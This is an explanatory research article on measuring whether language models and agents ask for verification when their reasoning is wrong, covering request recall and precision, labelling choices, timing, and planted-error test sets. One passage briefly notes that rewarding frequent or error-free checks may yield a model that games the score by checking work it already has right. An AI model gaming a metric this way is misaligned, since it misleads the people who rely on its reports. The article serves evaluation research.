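# Measuring whether a language model asks for verification when its reasoning is wrong

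## What is measured: requests for verification set against actual errors

Before giving an answer, a language model can have its work checked by redoing a calculation, running a test, calling a second model or asking a person. Measuring these verification requests means comparing the attempts where the model asked for a check with the attempts where it made a mistake. If the model can tell to some extent when its reasoning is wrong, it should ask for checks much more often on wrong attempts than on right ones. Checks take computing time or a person's time, so checking every answer is undesirable, but an error that goes unchecked reaches whoever relies on the result.

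Most of the research concerns reasoning models and agents. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before giving its final answer, and developers train such models largely by rewarding answers that a program marks as correct. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. These models often keep re-examining an answer after they reach it, which *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied in detail. An agent is a language model that uses tools by issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command.

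Suppose a reasoning model has to multiply 17 by 24. It writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 58, adds the two and gets 398. Then it writes "let me check this the other way round", splits the 17 instead of the 24, and gets 240 + 168 = 408. The whole attempt, from the first step to the final answer, is one trajectory. The candidate is the answer just before the check began, here 398. The sentence that opens the second calculation is the verification request. An agent could make the same request by calling a calculator or by asking a person whether the calculation looks right.

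In this case, the model requested verification of a wrong candidate, so the request was needed. If the model had correctly calculated 17 × 4 as 68, the candidate would have been 408 and the same request would have been unnecessary. If the model had stopped at 398, it would have given a wrong candidate without requesting verification.

### Request, verdict and repair

People easily confuse the request with two later events in the multiplication, the verdict and the repair. The verdict came when the second calculation disagreed with the first, so the check found the fault. The repair came when the model replaced 398 with 408.

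*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the request for verification, the verdict and the repair in a study of terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer's command line. In one example, the model GLM-5.2 had to finish an incomplete proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The agent filled in the missing parts. The researchers later replayed the session up to that point and ran the task's official grader, which failed the proof. The agent had no access to that result. It ran the Coq compiler on its own file (the request), the compiler rejected a step (the verdict), and the agent rewrote the step and compiled again without errors (the repair).

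Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. A model may ask for a check on the right candidate but then test the wrong property, so that the verdict is "no error found". A check may also crash or time out, and Luo and colleagues give that case its own verdict, "unresolved", because it gives no evidence either way. A model may also learn of a fault and fail to fix it, or make a right answer wrong. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that when a model judged its own answers with a single call and then revised the ones it had flagged, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

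Several papers report a "recall" that measures how well a model identifies its errors, not whether it requests verification. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, recall is the fraction of incorrect responses that the model flags after the procedure tells it to judge them. *SVSR* (2026), on models that reason over images as well as text, uses "error recall" for the share of a model's wrong answers or steps that it identifies as wrong, and lists changes from incorrect to correct and from correct to incorrect separately. These are sensible measures of checking, but a model could do very well on them without ever requesting a check unprompted.

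### The table and the three rates

Each trajectory with a candidate falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the candidate was wrong and whether the model asked for a check. In the invented example used here, a model makes 1,000 attempts and gets 200 wrong before any check, so its error rate is 20% and its pre-check accuracy is 80%.

| | Model asked for a check | Model did not ask | Total |
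|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidate wrong** | *a* = 90 | *b* = 110 | 200 |
| **Candidate right** | *c* = 60 | *d* = 740 | 800 |
| **Total** | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Three rates follow from the cells:

- **Request recall** is the share of wrong candidates on which the model asked for a check: *a* / (*a* + *b*) = 90 / 200 = 45%.
- **Request precision** is the share of requests that fell on wrong candidates: *a* / (*a* + *c*) = 90 / 150 = 60%.
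- **Needless-request rate** is the share of right candidates on which the model asked for a check: *c* / (*c* + *d*) = 60 / 800 = 7.5%.

Recall matters most to the people who depend on the answers, because the other 55% of the wrong candidates (110) reach them unchecked. Precision matters to whoever does the checking, because four in ten requests are for work that is correct. The needless-request rate measures how often the model requests checks on correct work.

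No single rate is enough to evaluate a model's requests for verification. A model that asked on every trajectory would have a recall of 100%, but its needless-request rate would also be 100% and its precision would be 20%, the same as its error rate. The terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied come close to this, since they check almost every candidate. A model that asked only once in 1,000 trajectories, and happened to be wrong that time, would have a precision of 100% but a recall of 0.5%.

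The share of correct decisions about whether to ask is a misleading summary of the table when most candidates are right. In the example, that share is (90 + 740) / 1,000, or 83%, but a model that never asked for anything would score 80%, because it would be "correct" on all 800 right candidates. Measuring the verdict by accuracy has the same problem. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2 judge its own multiple-choice answers about current events. The judgements matched the truth 66.30% of the time, but precision and recall were both 15.65%. The model had answered only 32.92% of the questions correctly, so calling every answer wrong would have scored about 67%.

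Ye and colleagues interpret this as indiscriminate overconfidence, but their figures better fit a model that rejects nearly every answer. On academic questions drawn from its training data, the model was right 75.53% of the time, yet its judgements matched the truth in only 28.00% of cases. Rejecting every answer would have produced a match in about 24%. Under either interpretation, the agreement figure mostly reflects how many answers were wrong.

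### Why task accuracy does not settle it

Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks that a model gets right. If the graders mark the candidate, the model in the example scores 80% whether it asks for 150 checks or none. If they mark the final answer, the score reflects both the request and everything that happens after it. Suppose the checks find 60 of the 90 errors and the model repairs 45 of those without breaking any correct answers. Its final accuracy is then 84.5%. A second model with the same 200 errors requests checks on only 50 of them, but the checks find all 50 and the model repairs them all. It finishes at 85.0%, so final accuracy ranks it slightly higher, even though it requests checks on a smaller share of its errors (a request recall of 25% against 45%).

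Lucky guesses are another problem. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets the same score as one that would have asked. Their benchmark removes or muddles information in programming and database tasks and gives the agent a tool for asking a simulated human questions. It matches the table above more closely than most published work does, because it reports precision and recall for the asking itself.

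When they had all the information they needed, GPT-5.4 solved 86.0% of HiL-Bench's database-query tasks within three attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7%. When information was missing, both models had a precision of 54.3%, but GPT-5.4's recall was 22.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's was 61.2%, a difference that could not have been predicted from their scores with full information. HiL-Bench's recall is related to request recall but should not be substituted for it, because it measures how many gaps in the task the agent uncovers by asking questions, whereas request recall counts candidates that are wrong. HiL-Bench does not score cases where an agent has all the information it needs but reasons badly from it.

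A model's improvement at a task is not sufficient evidence that it has become better at spotting errors. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models to produce better mathematical answers, then asked them to judge solutions written by another model. Judging accuracy hardly changed for the smallest model (45.58% to 45.95%), fell for the middle one (59.82% to 55.19%) and rose for the largest (64.46% to 68.84%). The largest model's gain means that the two abilities have some connection. Because the models were asked to judge another model's work, the experiment did not test whether they notice their own errors unprompted.

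### Why the number of checks does not settle it either

The model in the example requested 150 checks over its 1,000 attempts. If it had placed the same 150 requests at random, with no information about which candidates were wrong, about 30 would have fallen on wrong candidates and 120 on right ones, for a recall of 15% and a precision of 20%.

Evidence from real models gives good reason to distrust the count. Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 trajectories from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They located every point where a model reached an answer and graded each of those answers with a rule-based program. The models re-examined their answers more often on the easier problems. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four models, using GPT-5 to label each step of the written reasoning. The share of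 steps spent on reflection was highest on MATH500, the easier benchmark, and lower on the competition problems of AIME. Candidate answers are more often right on easy problems, so this pattern suggests that much of the checking goes to answers that do not need it. Within any one set of problems, however, the checks might still occur more often on wrong answers. Testing this requires filling in the two-by-two table trajectory by trajectory.

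Both studies also report that most checks change nothing. Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of re-examinations left the answer unchanged, and Long and colleagues found that between 85% and 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result. These figures don't measure the share of requests that were needless (one minus the precision), because they depend on what each check found, not on whether there was an error to find. Kang and colleagues count a re-examination as confirmatory both when a right answer stays right and when a wrong answer stays the same. In the second case, the request was warranted but the check failed. Long and colleagues call a recheck unnecessary if it found no error, so a recheck that missed a real error would also count as unnecessary.

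*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) counts the test files that agents write while repairing code. GPT-5.2 wrote them in only 12 of 500 tasks. Test writing varied more between models than between the tasks a given model solved and failed, and agents that wrote tests often wrote at least as many on failed tasks as on solved ones. The count therefore seems to reflect mainly the model's habits. The comparison is imperfect because "solved" describes the end of the attempt. If a test exposes a fault and the agent repairs it, the task counts as solved, and a well-placed request for verification looks as if it was made when the code was already correct.

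### The order of work

That last difficulty is why labelling has to come first. Someone must decide which sentences and tool calls count as requests, and must grade the candidate as it stood before the check. In the multiplication, the final answer of 408 is correct, so a grader who looked only at that answer would record the request as needless, even though the candidate was wrong when the model made the request.

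The test set needs enough wrong candidates to measure recall reliably. Researchers can plant mistakes in a trajectory or wait for the model to make its own. Waiting is slow with a strong model. At an error rate of 2%, 1,000 trajectories yield 20 wrong candidates, so each one changes recall by five percentage points.

With labels and a test set, the rates are simple to calculate by division, but they need careful interpretation because precision changes with the error rate even when the model's behaviour does not. The scores then need to be tested for ways to game them. A developer who rewards a model for checking often, or for checks that find no error, may end up with a model that checks what it already has right. It is worth counting how many of the 90 well-placed requests lead to a correct verdict and a working repair only after this testing.

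## Labelling: what counts as a request, what counts as an error, and when

To fill in the two-by-two table, a researcher must decide what one entry stands for, which acts are requests, which pieces of work are wrong, and when to judge them. Each choice can change recall and precision by tens of percentage points, even when the model stays the same.

### The unit: trajectory, candidate or step

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 15 pencils, gives away 30 pencils and packs the rest in bags of 10. How many bags does it fill? The right answer is 15. A model calculates 12 × 15 = 180, double-checks that product and gets 180 again. It then writes 180 − 30 = 140, which is wrong, and 140 ÷ 10 = 14. It checks the division ("14 × 10 = 140, yes") and repeats that the answer is 14.

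This transcript contains one slip, in the subtraction, and two checks. Its scores depend on the unit:

| What one entry stands for | Wrong entries | Wrong entries with a request | All entries with a request | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole trajectory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Each statement of the answer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Each step, wrong if it rests on an earlier mistake | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
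| Each step, wrong only if it contains a new mistake | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0% |

Scoring whole trajectories gives the model too much credit, because it would get the same 100% if it had checked only 12 × 15, where nothing was wrong.

Scoring each step gives the most detail, but the result depends on how graders treat inherited mistakes. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade proofs by three leading models step by step, marking a step wrong if it relied on an earlier wrong step. That rule is sensible for marking proofs, but applied to requests, it credits the pencil model for asking for a check on a division that was itself correct. The error rate also depends on whether steps or whole solutions are scored. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right in that benchmark, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout, so its error rate was below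 50% by step and about 94% by solution. Requests placed at random have a precision equal to the error rate, so a precision of 60% would be better than random when scoring steps but much worse than random when scoring solutions.

Labelling candidate answers is a practical compromise if they can be found in the text. Kang and colleagues used a language model as the extractor. They gave it each transcript with numbered lines and told it to record every line that stated the answer or left only a trivial step to it, including restatements. People reviewed 426 of these candidates and accepted the position of 94.1%. They reviewed only lines that the extractor had picked, so this figure doesn't measure how many candidates it missed. Qwen3-8B produced an average of 6.94 candidates per attempt on MATH500 and 3.72 on the harder AIME 2025. Counting them all would give an attempt at an easier problem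 nearly twice the weight of an attempt at a harder one, and some of the text between two candidates may be repetition.

Recording one entry per trajectory avoids that distortion. The entry is the answer just before the first check that followed a complete answer, or the final answer if there was no such check. Researchers studying checks of intermediate work can make a separate table by step.

### Detecting requests

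Tool calls are the easiest requests to find, because the log records each command and its order. But the log omits checks that a model makes in its written reasoning, and the same command can serve different purposes. An agent may run a program to test it or to produce the next file it needs. Luo and colleagues therefore count a command as verification only if the agent already has a complete candidate solution and uses the command to get outside evidence about whether that solution meets a requirement of the task. Declaring the work finished doesn't count, and neither does an unsupported judgement that it looks right. Studies of reasoning models would usually count an agent rereading its code and pronouncing it correct, but this definition excludes it, so request rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

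Researchers could ask the model to print a special marker whenever it begins a check. Long and colleagues considered this but found that models often failed to follow such instructions inside their reasoning, so a model might run a check without printing the marker. The instruction may also prompt more checks. Long and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to spot sentences that open a recheck, and it reached 97% accuracy. That figure is less impressive because always answering "no" would score 75% if the test data, like the training data, had three negative examples for each positive one. The labels also came from GPT-5 rather than people.

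Searching for phrases is easy, and many studies do it, but they search for different ones. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses only two English words, "wait" and "but", while *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) also searches for words such as "maybe" and "however". A search for "but" also matches sentences like "but *x* must be positive", which contain no check. *Through the Valley* (2025) uses a narrower list, with terms such as "recheck" and "double-check" but without "wait". Leaving out "wait" can make the count much lower. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), it accounted for about 97.2% of the reflections that a keyword search found in DeepSeek-R1's output.

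*ReflCtrl* (2025) compares a keyword search with labels from a judge model, Qwen3-32B, and reports that the search both missed and overcounted checks. It missed "Hold on, is that right?" because the sentence contains none of the keywords, and it counted one check several times when a keyword recurred within it.

A judge model that reads the transcript can recognise a check that uses no set phrase, and can ignore a "wait" that no check follows. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that judge models filtered out many false alarms from keyword searches but still misclassified some responses, particularly long and complex ones.

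To test a judge, people should label a random sample of transcripts without seeing its decisions. The sample has to include passages in which the judge found no request, so that we can estimate how many requests it misses. At least two people should label each passage, so that we can compare how often the judge disagrees with them to how often they disagree with each other.

A judge's false alarms distort the results more than their rate suggests. In the example of 1,000 attempts, the model asked for a check on 90 wrong candidates and 60 right ones. If the judge misses one request in ten, equally often for wrong and right candidates, measured recall falls from 45% to 40.5% and precision stays at 60%. If it instead labels one in ten of the 850 attempts without a request as having one, it adds 11 wrong candidates and 74 right ones to the count of requests. Precision then falls to 43%, and recall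 rises to 50.5%.

### Establishing errors

An answer key and a program that compares expressions are usually enough to grade problems with a short answer, but the program needs the answer in the right form. If a problem asks for *m* + *n* and the extractor records "*m* = 2, *n* = 3", the program may reject a correct answer. Reviewers found that 94.0% of the candidate answers extracted by Kang and colleagues had a suitable form, which leaves about 6% that the grader could misjudge.

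Locating a mistake within the reasoning requires more than an answer key. For arithmetic or puzzles with fixed rules, a program can calculate each intermediate state and compare it with the model's. For less structured problems, researchers often have a model continue many times from a given step and label the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. Pandit and colleagues object that these labels measure whether a step can lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. If the model easily recovers from a mistake, this method would label the mistaken step as good, and a request to check it would then seem unnecessary.

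Software tasks come with tests, but the tests can reject correct work or accept faulty work. *Veritas* (2026) ran the reference solutions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in its own environment. The solutions failed the benchmark's tests on 22 of 66 tasks and got no verdict on 10 more. *Veritas* also tried altered solutions, some cut short and some with a changed number or comparison. The tests accepted 44 candidates, of which 34 met every requirement of their task. Every request for verification looks justified on a task whose tests reject correct work, while a justified request looks needless if the tests accept faulty work. Running the reference solution first and dropping tasks on which it fails removes the more obvious cases.

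Experts can grade proofs and other open-ended work, but it takes them a long time. Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, who took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and 63 minutes to review it. The 200 solutions took over 500 hours. At the same pace, 1,000 trajectories would take about 2,550 hours.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

In the 17 × 24 example, a model might write 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58. The first product is ten too high and the second ten too low, so the sum is 408, the correct answer. The model then asks to double-check 17 × 4. The request is justified because that product is wrong, but a grader with only the answer key would label it unnecessary because 408 is correct. If the model then corrects only that product, it gets 418, and the grader would record that an unnecessary check made a correct answer wrong.

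Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, measured how often correct answers have correct reasoning. They divided *D*, the number of a model's attempts at a problem with both the right answer and accurate, complete reasoning, by *C*, the number with the right answer. They tracked this ratio while training a 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for correct answers. After 180 training steps, nearly all answers to the easier training questions were right, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning.

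Wen and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the grader. They ran it several times on each piece of reasoning and reported results under three rules: accept the reasoning if any run approved it, if most did, or only if all did. The three rules give a useful range of results, but repeated runs can't remove a mistake that the grader makes every time. They also checked some of its judgements on some of the hardest problems by hand.

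The effect on the table can be large. Suppose that 100 of the 800 right candidates in the running example rest on faulty reasoning, and that the model requested a check on 30 of those. If all 100 count as errors, there are 300 wrong candidates, 120 of them with a request. Precision rises from 60% to 80%, recall falls from 45% to 40%, and the needless-request rate falls from 7.5% to 4.3%. It is best to report both versions, because someone who needs only the answer may not care about the reasoning, while someone who will build on a proof does.

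For step labels on raw reasoning, as opposed to a finished proof, a mistake should make the candidate wrong only if the candidate still depends on it. Models try approaches and abandon them, so this rule excludes mistakes in abandoned lines, as well as those the model has already corrected.

### Timing

A request can be a response to an error only if it comes after the error. In the pencil problem, the model checked 12 × 15 before it made the subtraction error, so that check cannot count towards recall. For some errors, it is unclear where the error occurs. When a proof omitted a case, Pandit and colleagues had graders mark its conclusion as wrong, because no earlier line contained the fault. Under that convention, no check made before the conclusion counts.

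Graders also need to judge correctness at a fixed point, just before the check. If the model then repairs its error, as in the multiplication example, a grader who sees only the final answer would record a justified request as needless.

In the running example, the model repaired 45 of the 90 wrong candidates on which it requested a check. Grading the final answers would move those 45 into the "right" row:

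| | Graded before the check | Graded at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 155 |
| Wrong answers with a request | 90 | 45 |
| Right answers with a request | 60 | 105 |
| Request recall | 45% | 29% |
| Request precision | 60% | 30% |
| Needless-request rate | 7.5% | 12.4% |

The bias grows with the quality of the repairs. If the model had repaired all 90, recall and precision would both be zero.

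Grading only a model's final answer can miss many errors that the model made and then corrected. Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's first candidate answer on MATH500 was right in 92.2% of attempts and its final answer in 97.4%. Over 500 problems, that is 39 wrong first candidates and 13 wrong final answers, so grading only final answers would catch at most 13 of the 39. Part of the gap may come from first candidates extracted in the wrong form. On AIME 2024, the same model gained only 0.4 points between first and final answers, so the effect of grading only final answers varies with the problems.

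Some methods of finding the candidate have the same flaw. *The First Impression Problem* locates a model's first answer by searching for the earliest passage that contains its final answer. In the original multiplication, where the model changed 398 to 408 after a check, this search would skip 398 and pick 408. With agents, the candidate is often a set of files that later commands overwrite, so researchers have to rebuild the earlier state before grading it.

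### What a count of confirming rechecks can establish

All of these choices affect Long and colleagues' finding that 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirm earlier work. They studied Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on four sets of mathematics problems: AIME24, AIME25, AMC23 and MATH500. They split each transcript into steps at line breaks and used the step as their unit.

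GPT-5 first identified the reflective steps. A step counted as reflective only if it explicitly referred to the model's own reasoning and monitored, evaluated or revised it, so ordinary calculation did not count. GPT-5 then used the surrounding lines to divide reflective steps into "rechecks", which test an earlier result, and "rethinks", which change the approach, and set aside those it could not classify. Reflective steps often made up about a third or more of a transcript. In Qwen3-8B's transcripts, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps were rechecks.

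A recheck was "corrective" only if the earlier result was wrong and the recheck revealed the error, replaced the result with a correct one and introduced no new error. All other rechecks were "confirmatory". The instructions explicitly included "reaffirming a wrong result" in that group, along with checks that tested the wrong thing. GPT-5 received the reasoning but no answer key, so it had to judge for itself whether a result was wrong.

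A human expert labelled 1,000 of the reflective steps by the same scheme and agreed with GPT-5 on 887. Chance alone would produce about 41.6% agreement with these labels. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance was achieved, and here it was (0.887 − 0.416) / (1 − 0.416) = 0.81. Of the 113 disagreements, 89 were steps that GPT-5 declined to classify and 22 were between rechecks and rethinks. Only two were between corrective and confirmatory rechecks, although Long and colleagues attribute most disagreements to neighbouring categories like these. The boundary between rechecks and rethinks, which decides whether a step counts as a request, is therefore the uncertain one. GPT-5 had already called every step in the sample reflective, so the comparison also cannot show whether it missed requests at the first stage.

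Under another labelling scheme, GPT-5 marked a recheck "necessary" if it led to any correction, including a change of plan. The researchers used this scheme on a collection of about 10,000 past rechecks and discarded unclear cases. About 30% were labelled necessary, compared with the 5% to 15% that were corrective in the main analysis. The problems also differed, so the labelling rule may explain only part of the gap.

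Long and colleagues used this collection to decide which rechecks to interrupt. Interrupting every recheck they detected lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points in the three models they tested, so some rechecks evidently help, even if most change nothing. When they interrupted only rechecks that resembled past unnecessary ones, accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third.

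None of this gives the precision of the requests, meaning the share that fell on errors, because a confirmatory recheck can reaffirm a wrong result. Suppose 90 of 100 rechecks are confirmatory and 10 are corrective. If all 90 confirmed right results, precision is 10%. If 60 of the 90 reaffirmed wrong results, precision is 70%, though the corrective share is still 10%. Taken at face value, the published corrective shares set a minimum for precision of 5% to 15%, depending on the step, but no useful maximum.

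Recall is even harder to measure, because the analysis starts from rechecks and leaves out wrong results the model never rechecked. Suppose the 10 corrective rechecks each fell on a different error, and no other rechecks fell on errors. Recall would be 50% if the model left 10 other errors unchecked, and 5% if it left 190.

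## Building test sets with planted errors

Waiting for a strong model to make its own errors is slow, and researchers then have to work out where each attempt went wrong. Planting errors avoids both problems. Researchers change one step in a correct solution and have the model continue from there. They then know where the error is and what kind it is, and they get one from every problem. Results on planted errors may not carry over to errors that a model makes itself, so these sets can only supplement tests on a model's own errors.

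### From a problem to a labelled item

A bakery bakes 6 trays of 14 rolls, sells 39 rolls and packs the rest in boxes of 5. How many boxes does it fill? A program can produce thousands of such problems by putting new numbers into a template, and it can calculate each solution line by line: 6 × 14 = 84, 84 − 39 = 45, 45 ÷ 5 = 9.

The program then changes one line to a plausible mistake, such as 84 − 39 = 55, which someone could get by forgetting to borrow. The text can stop there, which tests whether the model checks a step before building on it. Alternatively, the program can recalculate the later lines from the wrong value, giving 55 ÷ 5 = 11 and an answer of 11 boxes. This version tests whether the model checks a finished answer, which is the candidate in the two-by-two table.

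*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), which tests a model that judges other models' solutions, makes the text consistent more simply, by replacing every occurrence of the correct final value with the same wrong number. In the bakery problem, that would give 45 ÷ 5 = 11, putting the fault in the division. Recalculating from a chosen line instead lets the researcher decide where the fault goes.

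Next, the researcher places the text at the start of the model's own reply and leaves the reply open, so that the model continues as if it had written the text itself. This is called prefilling. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does the same with corrupted reasoning inside the thinking that comes before a model's answer. Suppose the bakery text stops at "84 − 39 = 55". The model might continue in several ways:

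| What the model writes next | Request for a check? | On the planted error? |
|---|---|---|
| "Let me redo that subtraction. 84 − 39 = 45." | Yes | Yes |
| "55 ÷ 5 = 11. The answer is 11." | No | – |
| "45 ÷ 5 = 9. The answer is 9." | No | – |
| "Let me check 6 × 14. Yes, 84." | Yes | No |

In the third row, the model uses the right value without comment and never requests a check. Its final answer is correct, so a researcher who scored only final answers would wrongly credit it with requesting one. In the last row, the model requests a check of a correct step, so the request doesn't count towards recall when recall is measured per step.

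Graders also have to read anything the model writes between the supplied opening and its request for verification. If the opening is correct but the model then writes 45 ÷ 5 = 8 and asks for a check, the request is justified even though the researcher planted no error.

Planting errors with a program matters because a language model asked to write an incorrect step may write a correct one. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, chose program-generated problems because they had no evidence that GPT-4 could reliably produce errors and corrections. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had a language model write incorrect steps and insert them into the reasoning of other models. The problem in their printed example asks for a two-digit number *N* such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less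 than nine times *N*. The supposedly incorrect step states that 500 + *N* is 12 less than 9*N*, which is true because it only restates the problem. A test of verification requests that included this step would wrongly penalize a model for accepting it.

### Controls

Each faulty opening needs a clean version that is identical up to the changed line and stops at the same point. The share of clean versions after which the model requests a check is its needless-request rate. If a model requests a check after 45% of the faulty openings and 45% of the clean ones, it is not responding to the error. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* uses this design to test its judge. It makes five versions of each of 720 correct solutions, one unedited and four with different errors, for 3,600 in total.

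A clean twin cannot rule out that the model is reacting to the editing itself, so the researcher also needs an item with a harmless change, such as "taking 39 away from 84 leaves 45". The experiment by von Recum and colleagues shows why this item is needed. They collected correct reasoning from nine open models on 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved. They interrupted each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven edits. Two edits were meant to be harmless: adding a correct step written by another model, and paraphrasing the reasoning so far. Two inserted noise, and three inserted misleading material. The model then continued from the edited text eight times.

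A classifier labelled whether each of the next 20 sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. In unedited reasoning, 15.3% of sentences did. Doubt increased after most of the edits, and adding a correct step produced the smallest increase. In one case, a model responded to a correct step with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and then explained why. Without the added correct step as a control, some of the reaction to unfamiliar text would look like a reaction to errors.

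Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 7.6% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that the rewriting removed hedges and self-corrections and that the models then continued in the same confident style. The comparison is not quite even, because the paraphrase rewrote all the reasoning up to that point while the other edits changed or added a single step. Still, it suggests that the terse style of program-written solutions, which contain no hedges, may lower the request rate on faulty and clean items alike. One remedy is to take a correct solution that the model wrote itself and change one number in it.

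A model may not recognise even a carefully matched opening as its own work. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, recognised 9% to 35% of inserted passages that went against its usual preferences, with no false alarms. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models are measurably less certain about the next word when they continue text they did not write. Comparing results with the clean twin controls for part of this effect, because the twin is also inserted text.

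The planted errors should vary in position, size and type, because a model may catch some kinds and miss others. The bakery problem can test the effect of position. The wrong line can be 6 × 14 = 94, 84 − 39 = 55 or 45 ÷ 5 = 11. If the program carries the error through the remaining steps, all three versions end with 11 boxes, so the final answer can't explain any difference in how often the model asks for verification.

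Size is harder to isolate. Changing 45 to 46 is a smaller error than changing it to 55, but it leads to 9.2 boxes, and the fraction alone may prompt a check. Errors also differ in type. A model that misreads 39 as 34 gets 50 rolls and 10 boxes with correct arithmetic, so only rereading the problem would expose the error. Omissions are also worth including. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models on chains of reasoning about images and found that both the models and human readers had more trouble spotting missing premises than contradictions or fabrications. Researchers should report the rate for each type separately, because an average over all types depends on how many of each they included.

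The remaining control presents the same error as someone else's work by putting the faulty solution in the user's message instead of the model's reply. There is good reason to expect a difference, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. This control also needs clean twins, because showing a model a worked solution seems to invite comment, and the model may ask for verification more often whether or not the solution contains a mistake. If its request rate rises equally for faulty and clean solutions, the model has not become better at telling them apart.

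With seven edits, five positions, 600 problems and eight continuations of each version, von Recum and colleagues generated 168,000 continuations per model for mathematics alone. A smaller study could reasonably use fewer positions, but it should keep the matching versions without errors.

### The share of faulty items

The builder of a planted set chooses its error rate, which largely determines the precision. For example, a model might request a check on 45% of faulty items and 7.5% of clean ones. On a set of 400 faulty and 400 clean items, it makes 180 justified requests and 30 needless ones, so its precision is 86%. If the builder discards 300 of the faulty items, the same model makes 45 justified requests and 30 needless ones, and its precision falls to 60%. If the set has no clean items, any model that makes at least one request has a precision of 100%.

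Recall and the needless-request rate are the two figures to take from a planted set. Recall depends only on the faulty items and the needless-request rate only on the clean ones, so neither changes with the ratio of faulty to clean items. Precision in actual use depends on how often the model is wrong there, which can't be measured with a planted set.

### Training on mistakes followed by corrections

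Researchers have also used planted errors to train models. Ye, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model learns to correct itself if its training text contains mistakes followed immediately by corrections. They used iGSM, a collection of program-generated school mathematics problems in which each quantity depends on others. For instance, the number of film studios at a school might equal the combined number of two kinds of backpack. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, which keeps the numbers small. The difficulty lies in calculating each quantity after the ones it depends on.

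The most common mistake on these problems is to start calculating a quantity before its inputs are known. In the bakery problem, this would mean writing "the number of boxes is" before working out how many rolls are left. To make the training data, the program inserted false starts like this into correct solutions, with a fixed probability at the start of each sentence. It then added a special marker meaning "go back", followed by the correct sentence. The program could insert several false starts in a row.

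The researchers trained models from scratch on this material and compared them with models trained on the same amount of error-free text. In one experiment, the training problems needed at most 15 operations, and an insertion probability of 50% raised accuracy on test problems that needed 23 from 78% to 94%. Training on mistakes did not appear to teach the models to make many of their own, since at an insertion probability of 20% they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. According to the full version of the paper (2024), they retried heavily only on solutions that they ultimately got wrong. The marker combines a verification request with a verdict, because a model that writes it has already classified the last step as wrong.

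The same work examined whether models register their mistakes internally, even when trained on error-free text. The researchers used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Just after the model named the quantity it was about to calculate, the probe predicted whether that quantity could be calculated yet. The probe was right 99% of the time over all possible quantities, but it detected only about 60% of the mistakes the model made.

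Ye, Xu and colleagues take the 60% as evidence that a model often "knows" it has gone wrong. That seems fair, since the probe rarely raises false alarms. But the drop from 99% to 60% also means that the probe missed around 40% of the mistakes, which the overall accuracy hides because mistakes are rare. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), the companion paper on how such models reason, offers an explanation by tracing many of the mistakes to internal states that represent a quantity as ready to calculate when it is not. In such cases, there may be no internal warning that could prompt a request for verification.

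A model may also register an error and still fail to fix it. When the researchers had the model rewrite any sentence that the probe flagged, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose only from about 78% to 80%. They also tried a perfect detector, which is possible because a program can identify the correct order. Even with this detector and up to 50 retries per solution, accuracy reached only about 87%, compared with about 95% for models trained on mistakes and corrections.

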